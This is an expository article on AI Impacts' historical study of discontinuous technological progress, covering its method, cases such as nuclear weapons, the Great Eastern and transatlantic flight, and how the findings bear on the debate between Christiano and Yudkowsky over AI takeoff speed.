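# AI Impacts' study of sudden technological progress and its use in the debate over AI takeoff speed

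## What AI Impacts measured and what it found

AI Impacts is a research group, led by Katja Grace, that studies the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI). From 2015, its researchers searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in progress, in which a record, such as the fastest Atlantic crossing, moved much further than expected from its past progress. They wanted to know how likely such a jump is in AI. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's main page, explains that the frequency of jumps in other technologies can serve as a base rate, a starting estimate that evidence specific to AI then raises or lowers.

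The answer matters to a dispute over AI takeoff, the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. On this view, weaker AI will have transformed the world before anyone builds powerful AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can). In a fast takeoff, powerful AI arrives before weaker AI has transformed the economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of this view, said in a 2021 exchange with Christiano that he expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until the abrupt end.

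### The project

In January 2015, *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) presented nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors as the two most interesting cases of sudden progress found so far. AI Impacts published the study's main page on 2 February. In August it began offering between $50 and $500 for each good example, with the top price for a case as good as nuclear weapons (AI Impacts, 2015). It closed the offer in November 2016.

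AI Impacts received about ninety suggestions, some as bounty entries and others as answers to questions on Facebook and Quora. The researchers found a few more by searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, around fifty suggestions were still unexamined or unfinished at the end of 2019. Several people had worked on the cases by then, in somewhat different ways, and during 2019 the group tried to apply one method to the whole collection. The main results appeared in April 2020, on the updated main page and in a long post by Grace. The page lists Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo as its primary authors.

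### Measuring a jump

A metric is a quantity that someone can track over time, and choosing one requires judgment. For example, Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, a machine for pulling the seeds out of cotton, might have changed the weight of cotton that one worker cleaned in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or the number of injuries. The researchers preferred metrics that had findable data and seemed likely to contain a jump. They left out metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the weekly delivery of seltzer to Grace's street, an example from the methodology page.

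A researcher went through the data points in order and judged by eye what the trend had been up to each one. The trend could be linear (the same amount of progress each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year). The researchers treated doubtful cases as exponential and used other curves only where the data very clearly had another shape. They also decided how far back the current trend reached, since progress on a metric may be slow for decades and then speed up.

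The past rate of progress was then the plain average between two data points, the first in the current trend and the last before the new record. No one fitted a line through the points in between. Dividing the new advance by this rate turns it into years, and from these the researcher subtracted the years that had really passed. In symbols, if the trend starts at value *y*₀ in year *t*₀ and has reached *y*₁ in year *t*₁, then a new record *y*₂ in year *t*₂ is a jump of

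*D* = (*y*₂ − *y*₁) / *r* − (*t*₂ − *t*₁), where *r* = (*y*₁ − *y*₀) / (*t*₁ − *t*₀).

For an exponential trend, the logarithm of each value takes the place of the value.

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit advance equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and 5 years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The size of the jump also depends on the shape of the trend. If the metric had climbed from 500 to 600 over the previous fifty years, a linear trend would give the same 95-year jump, but an exponential trend would give a jump of about 74 years.

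Because of the subtraction, catching up with the past trend does not count as a jump. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress all at once, the jump is zero.

AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years or more ahead of the earlier trend a discontinuity, and a jump of at least a hundred years a large one. In each case, a researcher separately judged whether the jump was robust, meaning that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Where the data are sparse or noisy, a point can be a century ahead of the best guess and still be unsurprising. Argon flashes, an intense light source from 1943, were about 1,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in light intensity, but Grace judged the jump not robust.

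The count also omits the first step that any metric takes up from zero. For example, the first Xootr scooter raised the number of Xootr scooters in the world from zero to one. The earlier rate of progress was zero, so this step equals infinitely many years of progress at that rate. Every metric that starts at zero has such a step, so AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats these starts separately from jumps in an existing trend.

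### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The *Great Eastern*, a steamship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, shows how much a result can depend on the assumed curve. When it launched in 1858, it was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. The researchers had no long record of the world's largest ships, so they compared it with the Royal Navy's biggest battleships. This substitute seems reasonable, because three years earlier the largest ship in the world had been only about 4% bigger than the largest of these battleships.

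On an exponential trend, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead in tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years ahead in displacement (the ship's weight). But the naval data better fit a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. One divided by the cube of tonnage fell in nearly a straight line, which reaches zero in about 1869. On this curve, a ship of any size is due by then, so the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, could be ahead by no more than the years left until that date. Its lead shrinks from about 400 years to 11 in tonnage and 13 in displacement.

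The hyperbola's better fit to past data does not settle whether the *Great Eastern* was a discontinuity, because the curve soon rises to an infinite ship size and so must have stopped holding. The researcher Nuño Sempere took a different approach in an independent analysis, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, which notes that no passenger ship exceeded the *Great Eastern* in length until 1899 and puts the jump at about 40 years. AI Impacts kept to its usual preference for linear and exponential trends and counted the ship as a large, robust discontinuity. The results for the Royal Navy depend just as much on the choice of curve, with eleven jumps in tonnage and six in displacement on the usual curves and none on the hyperbola.

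The ship's size seems to have had little to do with demand. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the ship's holds never filled and that it lost money for years, until new owners used it to lay telegraph cable.

### The totals

The finished study covered 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and those 14 came from ten events.

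| Event | Date | Metric | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
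| Paris Gun (German long-range artillery) | 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 (payloads) |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | about 500 |
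| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The 14 jumps came from ten events because some of them broke several records at once. The pyramid produced jumps in three measures of height, the *Great Eastern* in two measures of size and the flight in two measures of speed.

Several of these jumps exist only on a narrow metric. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, and Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words. The 2,085-year jump is for a message of 140 characters. The Paris Gun fired a shell 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile, but the shell was small and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

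Eighteen of the 38 trends, including the study's two AI trends (chess and image recognition), had no jump of even ten years. An invention's fame was a poor guide to whether it caused a large jump. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths, partly because the previous drug was already a great improvement on mercury. The estimated jump for Whitney's cotton gin is 10 to 25 years, but it is based on dubious data, and US cotton production was already rising steeply when the gin appeared.

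### Two rates that seem to conflict

Large robust jumps were rare. The average trend had 0.001 of them per year, or about a 0.1% chance of one in any given year. Yet on average they accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend. Rare jumps can contribute this much if they are large enough. For example, a metric that gained one unit a year for a thousand years, plus 160 units in a single jump, would average 0.001 jumps per year and get 14% of its progress (160 of 1,160 units) from that jump.

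For a technology that is advancing fast, the 14% is a better guide than the yearly rate. If a field makes as much progress in ten years as it would once have made in a thousand, the yearly rate implies only about a 1% chance of a large jump in that decade. But the field has still made a thousand years' worth of progress, and about a seventh of the progress in the historical trends came in jumps. The 14% is also more relevant to whether AI will reach a particular level by a jump, because that question is about the amount of progress rather than the time it takes.

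The 14% figure has a weakness when applied to fast-moving fields, because AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the trend's earlier rate. A metric that doubles every year would have to grow about a thousandfold at once to count as a ten-year jump, and by a factor of around 10³⁰ to count as a hundred-year jump. A fast trend could therefore jump in ways that matter a great deal without being counted.

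### How far to trust the figures

The researchers picked trends that they thought might contain jumps, so the figures don't show how common jumps are in technology at large. AI Impacts offers them as a loose upper bound, though a few trends cover only short periods and may have had jumps at other times that the figures miss. The yearly rate also depends on how it is averaged. Pooling the years from all the trends gives 0.02% instead of 0.1%, largely because a few trends contribute thousands of early years with poor data.

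In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere later used a sample that nobody had picked for its jumps. Sempere took fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read briefly about each and judged that 12 had seen a big discontinuity. Sempere then assumed that a third of the 12 would prove large and robust on closer study, which gives roughly 10% of technologies and again a rate of about 0.1% a year. Because that third is a guess, the agreement is mildly reassuring at most. A member of the AI Impacts project replied that the two samples came from different stages of selection, and that of eight technologies examined by both Sempere and AI Impacts, AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all of them large and robust.

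Errors in the data are a smaller worry. AI Impacts expects that many minor errors remain, given how many its researchers have already found and corrected. Grace would not be surprised if more work changed the list of ten events by one or two, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

Even so, the results led Grace to think that jumps were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". Many cases suggested early on had turned out not to be jumps when checked, and she had taken this as a sign that few existed. Later the group came across jumps where it was not particularly looking for them, and she concluded that the early searches had not been very effective.

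### Where the jumps occurred

Most of the discontinuities were in what AI Impacts calls product features. A product feature is a single quality of a usable object, such as the size of a ship, that is good to have but is not the object's whole purpose. The 16 product-feature trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. For large discontinuities, the averages were 2 and 0.3. The six trends that tracked something closer to a product's overall performance had two discontinuities in total, neither large.

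The contrast is probably real, but the trends overlap a good deal. Four measures of building height had five to eight discontinuities each, and the two naval measures of ship size had seventeen in total, so buildings and ships account for roughly half of the 88. Old records of a ship's length are also easier to find than records of its value to its owners, and a jump in a poorly recorded metric is easy to miss.

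Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If the link is real, more fast progress is likely to follow a jump. Grace describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking. The method accounts for some of it, because when a trend bends sharply upward, the first record after the bend is well ahead of the old trend and so counts as a jump.

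The faster pace does not always last. After the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser, Egyptian builders broke the height record four more times within about a century and reached 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later.

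## Nuclear weapons: the clearest jump

Nuclear weapons were the largest jump among the ten events, at about 7,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) compares explosives by weight, giving an explosive a score of 2 if one kilogram of it is as powerful as two kilograms of TNT. Over roughly a thousand years, the best score rose from about 0.5 to about 2. Then in 1945 Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, scored about 4,500. The 7,000-year figure is a slight underestimate, because the calculation uses the weight of the whole bomb for Fat Man but only the weight of the explosive for earlier chemical explosives.

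### What the 7,000 years measure

The rounded scores allow a rough check. The rise from 0.5 to 2 was two doublings, or one every 500 years. At that pace, the rise from 2 to 4,500, a little over eleven doublings, would take about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' own trend covers a longer period, from 800 to 1942, which helps explain its higher figure. On a linear trend through the rounded scores, explosives gained 0.0015 points a year, so a gain of about 4,500 points would take three million years.

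The jump is enormous on either curve, so the case is much more secure than that of the *Great Eastern*. AI Impacts also tried a linear trend on its own data and an exponential one without the early gunpowder, and both gave more than 3,000 years. But the number of years is a poor guide to the size of the leap, since it is high partly because the earlier trend was very slow. Fat Man was about 2,250 times as powerful, by weight, as the best chemical explosive, whichever curve one assumes.

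Explosives then kept improving at a new pace. By 1960 the best weapons were 5 million times as powerful as TNT by weight, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015). Their power by weight had doubled another ten times in 15 years, or once every year and a half.

### Power per dollar

The jump is hard to find in the cost of explosive power. AI Impacts made these rough estimates, in approximately 2014 dollars:

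| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| US plan of 2013 for 3,000 nuclear weapons | $400 |

The $16,800 figure comes from an anecdote in which the pilot about to drop Fat Man told an admiral that the bomb cost about $25 million. The $111,000 figure spreads the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the bomb, over the nine bombs built by 1946. Both figures are higher than the price of TNT, but the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, not the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts concludes that nuclear weapons did not clearly improve explosive power per dollar at first. It found too few older prices to measure a jump.

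Militaries also have to deliver their explosives. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, points out that one plane can carry a nuclear weapon, while delivering the same power in small bombs takes many planes, and planes and crews cost far more than bombs. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosion. Christiano (2018), in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, estimates that the wartime bombs, including their development, cost about as much per death as firebombing. By 1950, when the United States had more than 100 nuclear weapons, they were about ten times cheaper than firebombing. On these figures, which Christiano offers as rough, nuclear weapons took about four years to develop and another four to become much cheaper than firebombing, while the economy as a whole was doubling about every twenty years.

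Christiano also guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been a decisive strategic advantage. Several commenters on the post disagreed. The United States had such a lead, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. But it had few bombs for most of that time, and it would have had to deliver them in slow bombers that the new jet fighters could shoot down. A technology may therefore take years to change the balance of power, even if it advances one metric by as much as thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate.

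The cost figures give some support to one explanation of why progress is usually smooth, which is that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find many small ones. If buyers of explosives cared more about cost than weight, cost should have improved more smoothly, as it seems to have done. Grace is more doubtful about another explanation, that people take up each project as soon as it is barely worth its price, so nothing is ever suddenly a bargain. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this explanation because they were both very powerful and very expensive, but nobody had considered building them earlier and decided that they cost too much. A few years before 1945, even most physicists thought they were impossible.

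### Four possible causes

Grace names four features of nuclear weapons that may help explain the jump: new physics, massive investment, a late realization that a bomb was possible, and a mechanism that needs a critical mass.

The new physics made a very large jump possible. Chemical explosives release energy from the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release it from inside the nucleus. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) lists the energy stored in a kilogram of various materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules and uranium about 80 million. The list has nothing between hydrogen fuel, at 142 megajoules, and the radioactive gas tritium, at about 580,000.

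But a gap in physics does not guarantee that the first device will be powerful. Per kilogram, Fat Man released only about one four-thousandth of the energy that uranium can in principle release. A worse bomb could have released far less and been no better than TNT. Grace gives the example of jet-powered cars, which can go much faster than cars with piston engines. The first ones to take the speed record were only slightly faster than their rivals, and the large gains came later.

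The need for a critical mass may explain why nuclear weapons did not start out weak. A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. With too little material, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Grace concluded that weak nuclear weapons were basically impossible. The essayist Gwern objected in a comment that a bomb made from low-grade plutonium can fizzle, blowing itself apart before it releases much energy, and that the United States later built a warhead, the Davy Crockett, with the power of only about 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that the Davy Crockett was very small, so its power by weight was much closer to that of other nuclear weapons. Neither commenter could say whether a weak bomb would have been easier to build in 1945.

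The critical mass can explain only a small part of the 7,000 years. Scientists discovered fission, the splitting of the nucleus, in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Grace calculates that even if weak nuclear weapons had appeared immediately after the discovery and improved steadily until 1945, explosives would still have made about a thousand years of progress each calendar year.

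The work began on such a large scale partly because physicists mostly did not think a bomb plausible until about 1939, when it was already worth a huge effort. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

The spending probably affected when the bomb arrived more than how powerful it was. According to Grace, a country that spent a little each year would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then powerful ones. Spending may also have been high because the bomb had to be powerful. Grace compares this to toothpaste sold only in large buckets, which people would buy even though they would prefer a small tube. The war also made speed valuable. About half the project's cost went on enriching uranium by several methods at once, and other countries later built their bombs for much less.

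Rick Korzekwa, an AI Impacts researcher, puts more weight on the production of fissile material. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) observes that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value. The first nuclear weapon is the clearest exception. Korzekwa thinks this is because the Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, and had very little uranium and plutonium. Otherwise, its scientists would probably have started with a test device too large and heavy to use as a weapon.

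A critic replied that the physics of the critical mass had already ruled out a useful trial at low power. Korzekwa answered that learning to produce uranium and plutonium in quantity was part of the technical progress, and that the energy of the reaction doesn't fully explain the suddenness. Lasers, by comparison, had at least as large a physical advantage over other lights as nuclear weapons had over TNT, but building one was cheap, so the first one didn't need to be useful. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb cost about a billion dollars.

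The critic remained unconvinced, arguing that anyone who can freely choose the metric and period can find a smooth trend behind any invention. The important fact after 1945 was that nuclear reactions release about a million times more energy than chemical ones. People could have learned this in advance from measurements of atomic masses, but not from the record of past explosives.

These two accounts are compatible. The physics explains how powerful a bomb could be, and the years spent building factories explain why the first one appeared in 1945 rather than 1940. A graph of explosive power doesn't reflect that work until the first bomb explodes.

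### The reactor that was almost critical

Christiano argues that progress is generally gradual because a worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it usually comes first, and it has almost as much impact. He calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception in the historical record. He has said he would be fairly persuaded of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as those for a nuclear jump.

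*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* begins those arguments with the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Energy per unit of weight matters a great deal in war. It matters less in making electricity, where nuclear power does not seem to have caused a major jump. Finally, the chain reaction makes it hard to save money by building a weaker or less reliable bomb, so Christiano's argument that worse versions come first makes no strong prediction about nuclear weapons.

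This is a demanding standard for arguments about AI. In 1935, only ten years before the nuclear jump, hardly anyone could have made a strong case for it, because few physicists thought a bomb was possible. The lack of an equally good argument for a jump in AI is some evidence against one, but the nuclear case shows that a good argument may not be available until shortly before the jump.

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much comfort to take from weaker early versions of a technology. Yudkowsky accepts that such versions usually exist. For example, an hour before physicists at the University of Chicago built the first critical reactor, one that could sustain its own chain reaction, there was a reactor that was almost critical.

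Yudkowsky's point is that a feedback process behaves very differently on either side of a threshold. In a reactor, the multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. Yudkowsky compares a *k* of 0.999 with a *k* of 1.001. Suppose that a steady source adds *S* neutrons to the reactor in each generation. After *n* generations, the number of neutrons is

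*N* = *S* × (1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹) = *S* × (1 − *k*ⁿ) / (1 − *k*).

If *k* is 0.999, just below the threshold, *k*ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the number of neutrons levels off at *S* / 0.001, or 1,000 times the source. If *k* is 1.001, each group of neutrons grows by 0.1% per generation and is about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 generations. With the source still running, the reactor then holds about 22 million times *S*, and the number keeps growing.

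A smooth change in an input can cause an abrupt change in the output. Adding uranium to a reactor piece by piece raises *k* gradually, but a difference of 0.002 can determine whether the reaction levels off or grows without limit. Yudkowsky applies this to AI that improves AI, where each gain could lead to more or less than one further gain of the same size. A slightly weaker AI would therefore not necessarily have only a slightly weaker effect on the world.

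The 7,000-year jump does not strengthen this argument. As Grace pointed out in 2015, a reactor going critical and the sudden rise in the power of explosives are different events. Older explosives also used chain reactions, and the jump in power came from replacing chemical reactions with nuclear ones. Grace sees no obvious equivalent of that change in AI.

No one has yet shown, also, that AI development has a threshold like the reactor's. Christiano rejects such models outright. He expects that years before any AI could improve itself explosively within a day, another could do so within a month.

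Even if the threshold exists, a slow approach to it would give plenty of warning. A reactor multiplies the neutrons from its source by 10 when *k* is 0.9, by 100 when it is 0.99 and by 1,000 when it is 0.999. The last step took an hour in Yudkowsky's example, but if *k* took decades to rise through these values, the output would grow a great deal before the reactor became critical.

How fast the reaction grows beyond the threshold depends on the length of a generation. After 100 generations, the reactors with *k* at 0.999 and 1.001 are still at similar levels, about 95 and 105 times the source. Ten thousand generations take ten seconds if each lasts a thousandth of a second, but more than 800 years if each lasts a month. For AI, a generation would be the time needed to turn one improvement into the next, which has to be estimated from AI research itself.

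## Flight: steady improvement and a sudden Atlantic record

Planes became faster fairly steadily for half a century. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) covers the official records for piloted aircraft from 1903 to 1976 and finds only one discontinuity, a jump equal to 19 years of progress at the previous rate. On 10 March 1956, the test pilot Peter Twiss flew a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, at 1,132 mph. This beat the previous year's record by more than 300 mph, according to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*. The record had risen by an average of 16 mph a year until then, and AI Impacts calculates that it rose by 129 mph a year from then until 1965.

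Planes caused one of the ten large, robust jumps on another metric, the speed of Atlantic crossings. Passenger liners had been crossing a little faster every few years since about 1840, in competition for an unofficial title called the Blue Riband. Only one of their records up to 1909 counts as a discontinuity, a jump of just ten years. In June 1919 the British aviators John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland. They took around 16 hours and averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the best liner.

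AI Impacts puts the jump for passengers at 351 years. It uses the same data for military payloads, and so gets the same figure, because until the late 1950s a weapon could cross the ocean only in a vehicle with a crew.

### Why the Atlantic record jumped

To cross the Atlantic in a single hop, a plane had to fly about 1,600 miles by Grace's estimate, but the first planes flew only hundreds of feet. Until 1919, only faster ships could raise the Atlantic speed record, however fast planes became.

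A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, another plane crossed the Atlantic in stages. Its longest leg covered more than half the distance in about 15 hours, but the whole journey took more than ten days, longer than the nine or so that a record-breaking steamship of the 1850s would have needed.

Grace asks what would have happened if the Wright brothers' first powered plane, the Flyer of 1903, had been able to cross the Atlantic. Its top speed was about 30 mph, which liners did not average until 1909. It would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. This comparison favors the Flyer, because it uses the plane's top speed but a ship's average speed over thousands of miles. Grace thinks the Flyer was probably not ahead at all on a consistent comparison.

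The gap opened up over the next 16 years. The Flyer's 30 mph is about 26 knots, so planes gained some 80 knots by 1919, or 5 knots a year. The liner record rose from 18.6 knots in 1884 to about 26 in 1909, or 0.3 knots a year. One year of progress in planes therefore equaled about 17 years of progress in liners. Each year that planes couldn't cross the ocean added about 16 years to the jump (17 minus the year that passed), for a total of roughly 260 years over the 16-year period. AI Impacts' figure is higher, presumably because its trend includes the slower progress before 1884.

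On the same rough figures, the jump would have been about half as large if planes had had enough range to cross the Atlantic in 1911. If they had had that range in 1903, there would have been a bend in the record instead, as planes took over from ships, which were improving more slowly. The large jump depended on planes becoming faster than ships well before they could cross the Atlantic.

This pattern may explain more than one of the ten events. Four of them, including both telegraph cables, were jumps in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Telegraphs were already fast on land, but they could not carry messages between London and New York until a cable spanned the ocean.

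AI Impacts also notes that the record moved much more smoothly while liners were racing for the Blue Riband than it did later, when fewer people seem to have cared about it. It takes this as weak support for the idea that jumps are more common in metrics that get little attention. The 1919 flight fits this idea poorly, because shipping companies had competed over the metric for about eighty years. Their efforts kept the progress of ships smooth, but the jump came from aircraft, which had been improving outside that competition.

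### The missile and its forecast

In August 1957 the Soviet Union first successfully tested the R-7, an intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at about 10,000 knots, a jump of about 500 years. By Grace's rough calculation, the shortest time a weapon could take to travel between Moscow and New York fell from 14 hours to 24 minutes.

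A plane can cross an ocean slowly if it carries enough fuel. A ballistic missile can't, because it is unpowered for most of its flight and its speed determines how far it goes. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at speed *v* and at the best angle, 45 degrees, travels a distance of

*R* = *v*² / *g*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To travel 1,600 miles, or about 2,600 kilometres, it has to start at about 5,000 metres per second. Its horizontal speed is then *v* / √2, or roughly 7,000 knots. Any ballistic missile that crossed the Atlantic in the 1950s was bound to beat the planes of the time by hundreds of years of progress.

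AI Impacts was not sure how fast the R-7 flew, but the same formula makes the result fairly secure. The jump would be smaller than a hundred years only if the missile's horizontal speed was below 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

Grace argues that someone watching the trends could have forecast this jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds. Once rockets were fast enough for intercontinental range, the record for delivering weapons would jump to their speed. Rocket progress was visible well before 1957, since AI Impacts records that the German V-2 reached an altitude of 85 kilometres in 1942 and about 175 kilometres in 1944. But Grace is arguing with hindsight. A forecaster in 1950 would have had to follow rockets rather than the existing record and recognize that range was the obstacle.

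Yudkowsky is generally sceptical of forecasts from historical trends, but in the 2021 discussions he accepted that people can sometimes predict a surprising event when a quantity follows a steady graph, the threshold on it is not far off, and they know what crossing it will mean. The missile was such a case, with a known threshold set by the width of an ocean, but nobody has an equivalent figure for AGI.

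As with the power of nuclear weapons, a jump in speed does not necessarily mean a jump in value for money. AI Impacts gives the example of an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. In theory, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the price could rise almost as much as the usefulness. The 1919 flight shows that speed can rise much more than value, since a converted bomber with two men on board could not replace a passenger liner.

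### The Wright brothers

In the same discussions, Christiano asked for any technology besides nuclear weapons whose impact had been as abrupt as the one Yudkowsky expected from AI. Yudkowsky answered that the Wright Flyer would do just as well. The brothers had built prototypes before it, he said, but these were not planes that flew 80% slower. They did not fly. (Some were gliders that could carry a pilot, but none could fly under its own power.)

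Yudkowsky thinks the first flight simply happened one day. People can later fit it into a long story about travel, but he doubts that anyone at the time could have used that story to predict it. He expects AGI to arrive similarly.

Christiano replied that the Flyer had to become much better before it was important, and that flight became more like an industry during that improvement. He thinks this is closely connected to why so few people worked on flight at first. Making something valuable usually takes a great deal of work, and more people join in as the likely rewards grow, so a pair of brothers can be first when the first version is worth very little.

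Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, explained that Christiano expects smooth progress in things that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in the height reached by a flying machine, which almost nobody was trying to improve in 1903. In his view, AI's equivalent of the first flight has already happened, in systems such as AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and AI is now in a long period of investment like the one that followed in aviation. Yudkowsky thinks the first flight corresponds to AGI. They therefore disagree more about which event in AI resembles the first flight than about what happened in 1903.

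The Flyer's record favours Christiano, since the plane would have been no great improvement on a liner even with unlimited range. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned how far this applies to other prototypes. He agreed that the first AGI will be poor compared with later ones, but said it could still be far more capable than any AI before it. How weak a prototype is depends on the physics of the technology, and no general law makes the first plane, the first nuclear bomb and the first AGI equally weak. Bensinger therefore thinks that a base rate drawn from all technologies is of little use once people know which technology they are discussing. He compared relying on it to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

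Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, defended the base rate. He argued that if discoveries in many fields rarely have large immediate effects, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it. If one technology in twenty had such an effect, Shah would start with a 5% probability for a new technology and adjust for what is known about it. Learning that a bomb used entirely new physics, for example, would justify a much higher figure. He saw nothing comparable in AI and expected AGI to be a scaled-up version of existing systems. Bensinger thought that humans, whose general intelligence had already transformed the world once, were a better guide than bridges or steamships.

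Shah's argument is a sound starting point, and it leaves room for Bensinger's evidence. They can't use the history of aircraft to decide how far to move from 5%, because that depends on whether AGI differs in kind from earlier AI.

### First steps from zero

The smooth airspeed record does not refute Yudkowsky either. It starts in 1903, so it shows only how planes improved once they existed. AI Impacts does not count a metric's first step up from zero, so its method cannot show whether the first flight was a jump.

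The omission would matter if important technologies often "start high", with a first version that already does very well on something people care about. New technologies clearly start high in some respects. The first plane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build one slightly larger than an albatross first, but a plane's width has little effect on society. AI Impacts argues that an important first step should usually cause a jump in some broader metric that people could already measure. For example, an AI whose new ability revolutionized the economy would abruptly improve people's ability to turn resources into profit.

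The speed of crossing the Atlantic is a broader metric of this kind, with records going back to Columbus. The Flyer did not improve it in 1903, which is consistent with AI Impacts' reply, because the Flyer was not yet useful for travel. The metric jumped as soon as a plane could carry people across the ocean.

The 16-year delay is still a problem for using broad metrics as a warning. Someone who judged aircraft only by the Atlantic record would have concluded in 1918 that they had contributed nothing. The speed and range of planes, which were improving steadily, provided better evidence.

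The reply is also partly true by definition. AI Impacts says that a new technology that caused no jump in any broader goal would not be interesting, which makes a counterexample hard to find. To test the claim, someone would have to choose the broader metric before seeing the results. AI Impacts acknowledges that it may have failed to look properly at very broad metrics, and says that a counterexample would make the argument for starting high more convincing.

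The 16-year delay between the first flight and the Atlantic record was specific to the width of the ocean and the rate at which planes gained range. If the ocean had been narrower, planes would have broken the record sooner and by a smaller margin. If their speed and range had both improved ten times as fast, they would have broken it by about the same margin less than two years after the first flight.

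## Does the historical record apply to AI?

On 24 February 2018, Grace and Christiano each published a survey of the arguments for a sudden jump near AGI. They had the same idea independently, and each linked to the other's survey. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) called the debate disappointing because few people in it had changed anyone else's mind. She found none of the arguments on her list compelling, but she suspected she was missing something because many people who had thought about the subject took a sudden takeoff seriously.

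Both surveys came two years before the finished data on historical jumps. At that point AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of ten years or more.

### The case for gradual progress

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first and has nearly as much impact, and he applies this general argument to AGI. If it holds, the world will already have changed enormously by the time anyone builds an extremely powerful AI.

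He gives a financial version of the argument. Suppose a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have justified spending half as much on an AI that would merely transform the world, because it would bring six months of huge profits.

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense is still fast by ordinary standards. If world output doubles in four years, it grows by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. He has put the chance of a fast takeoff at roughly 30%.

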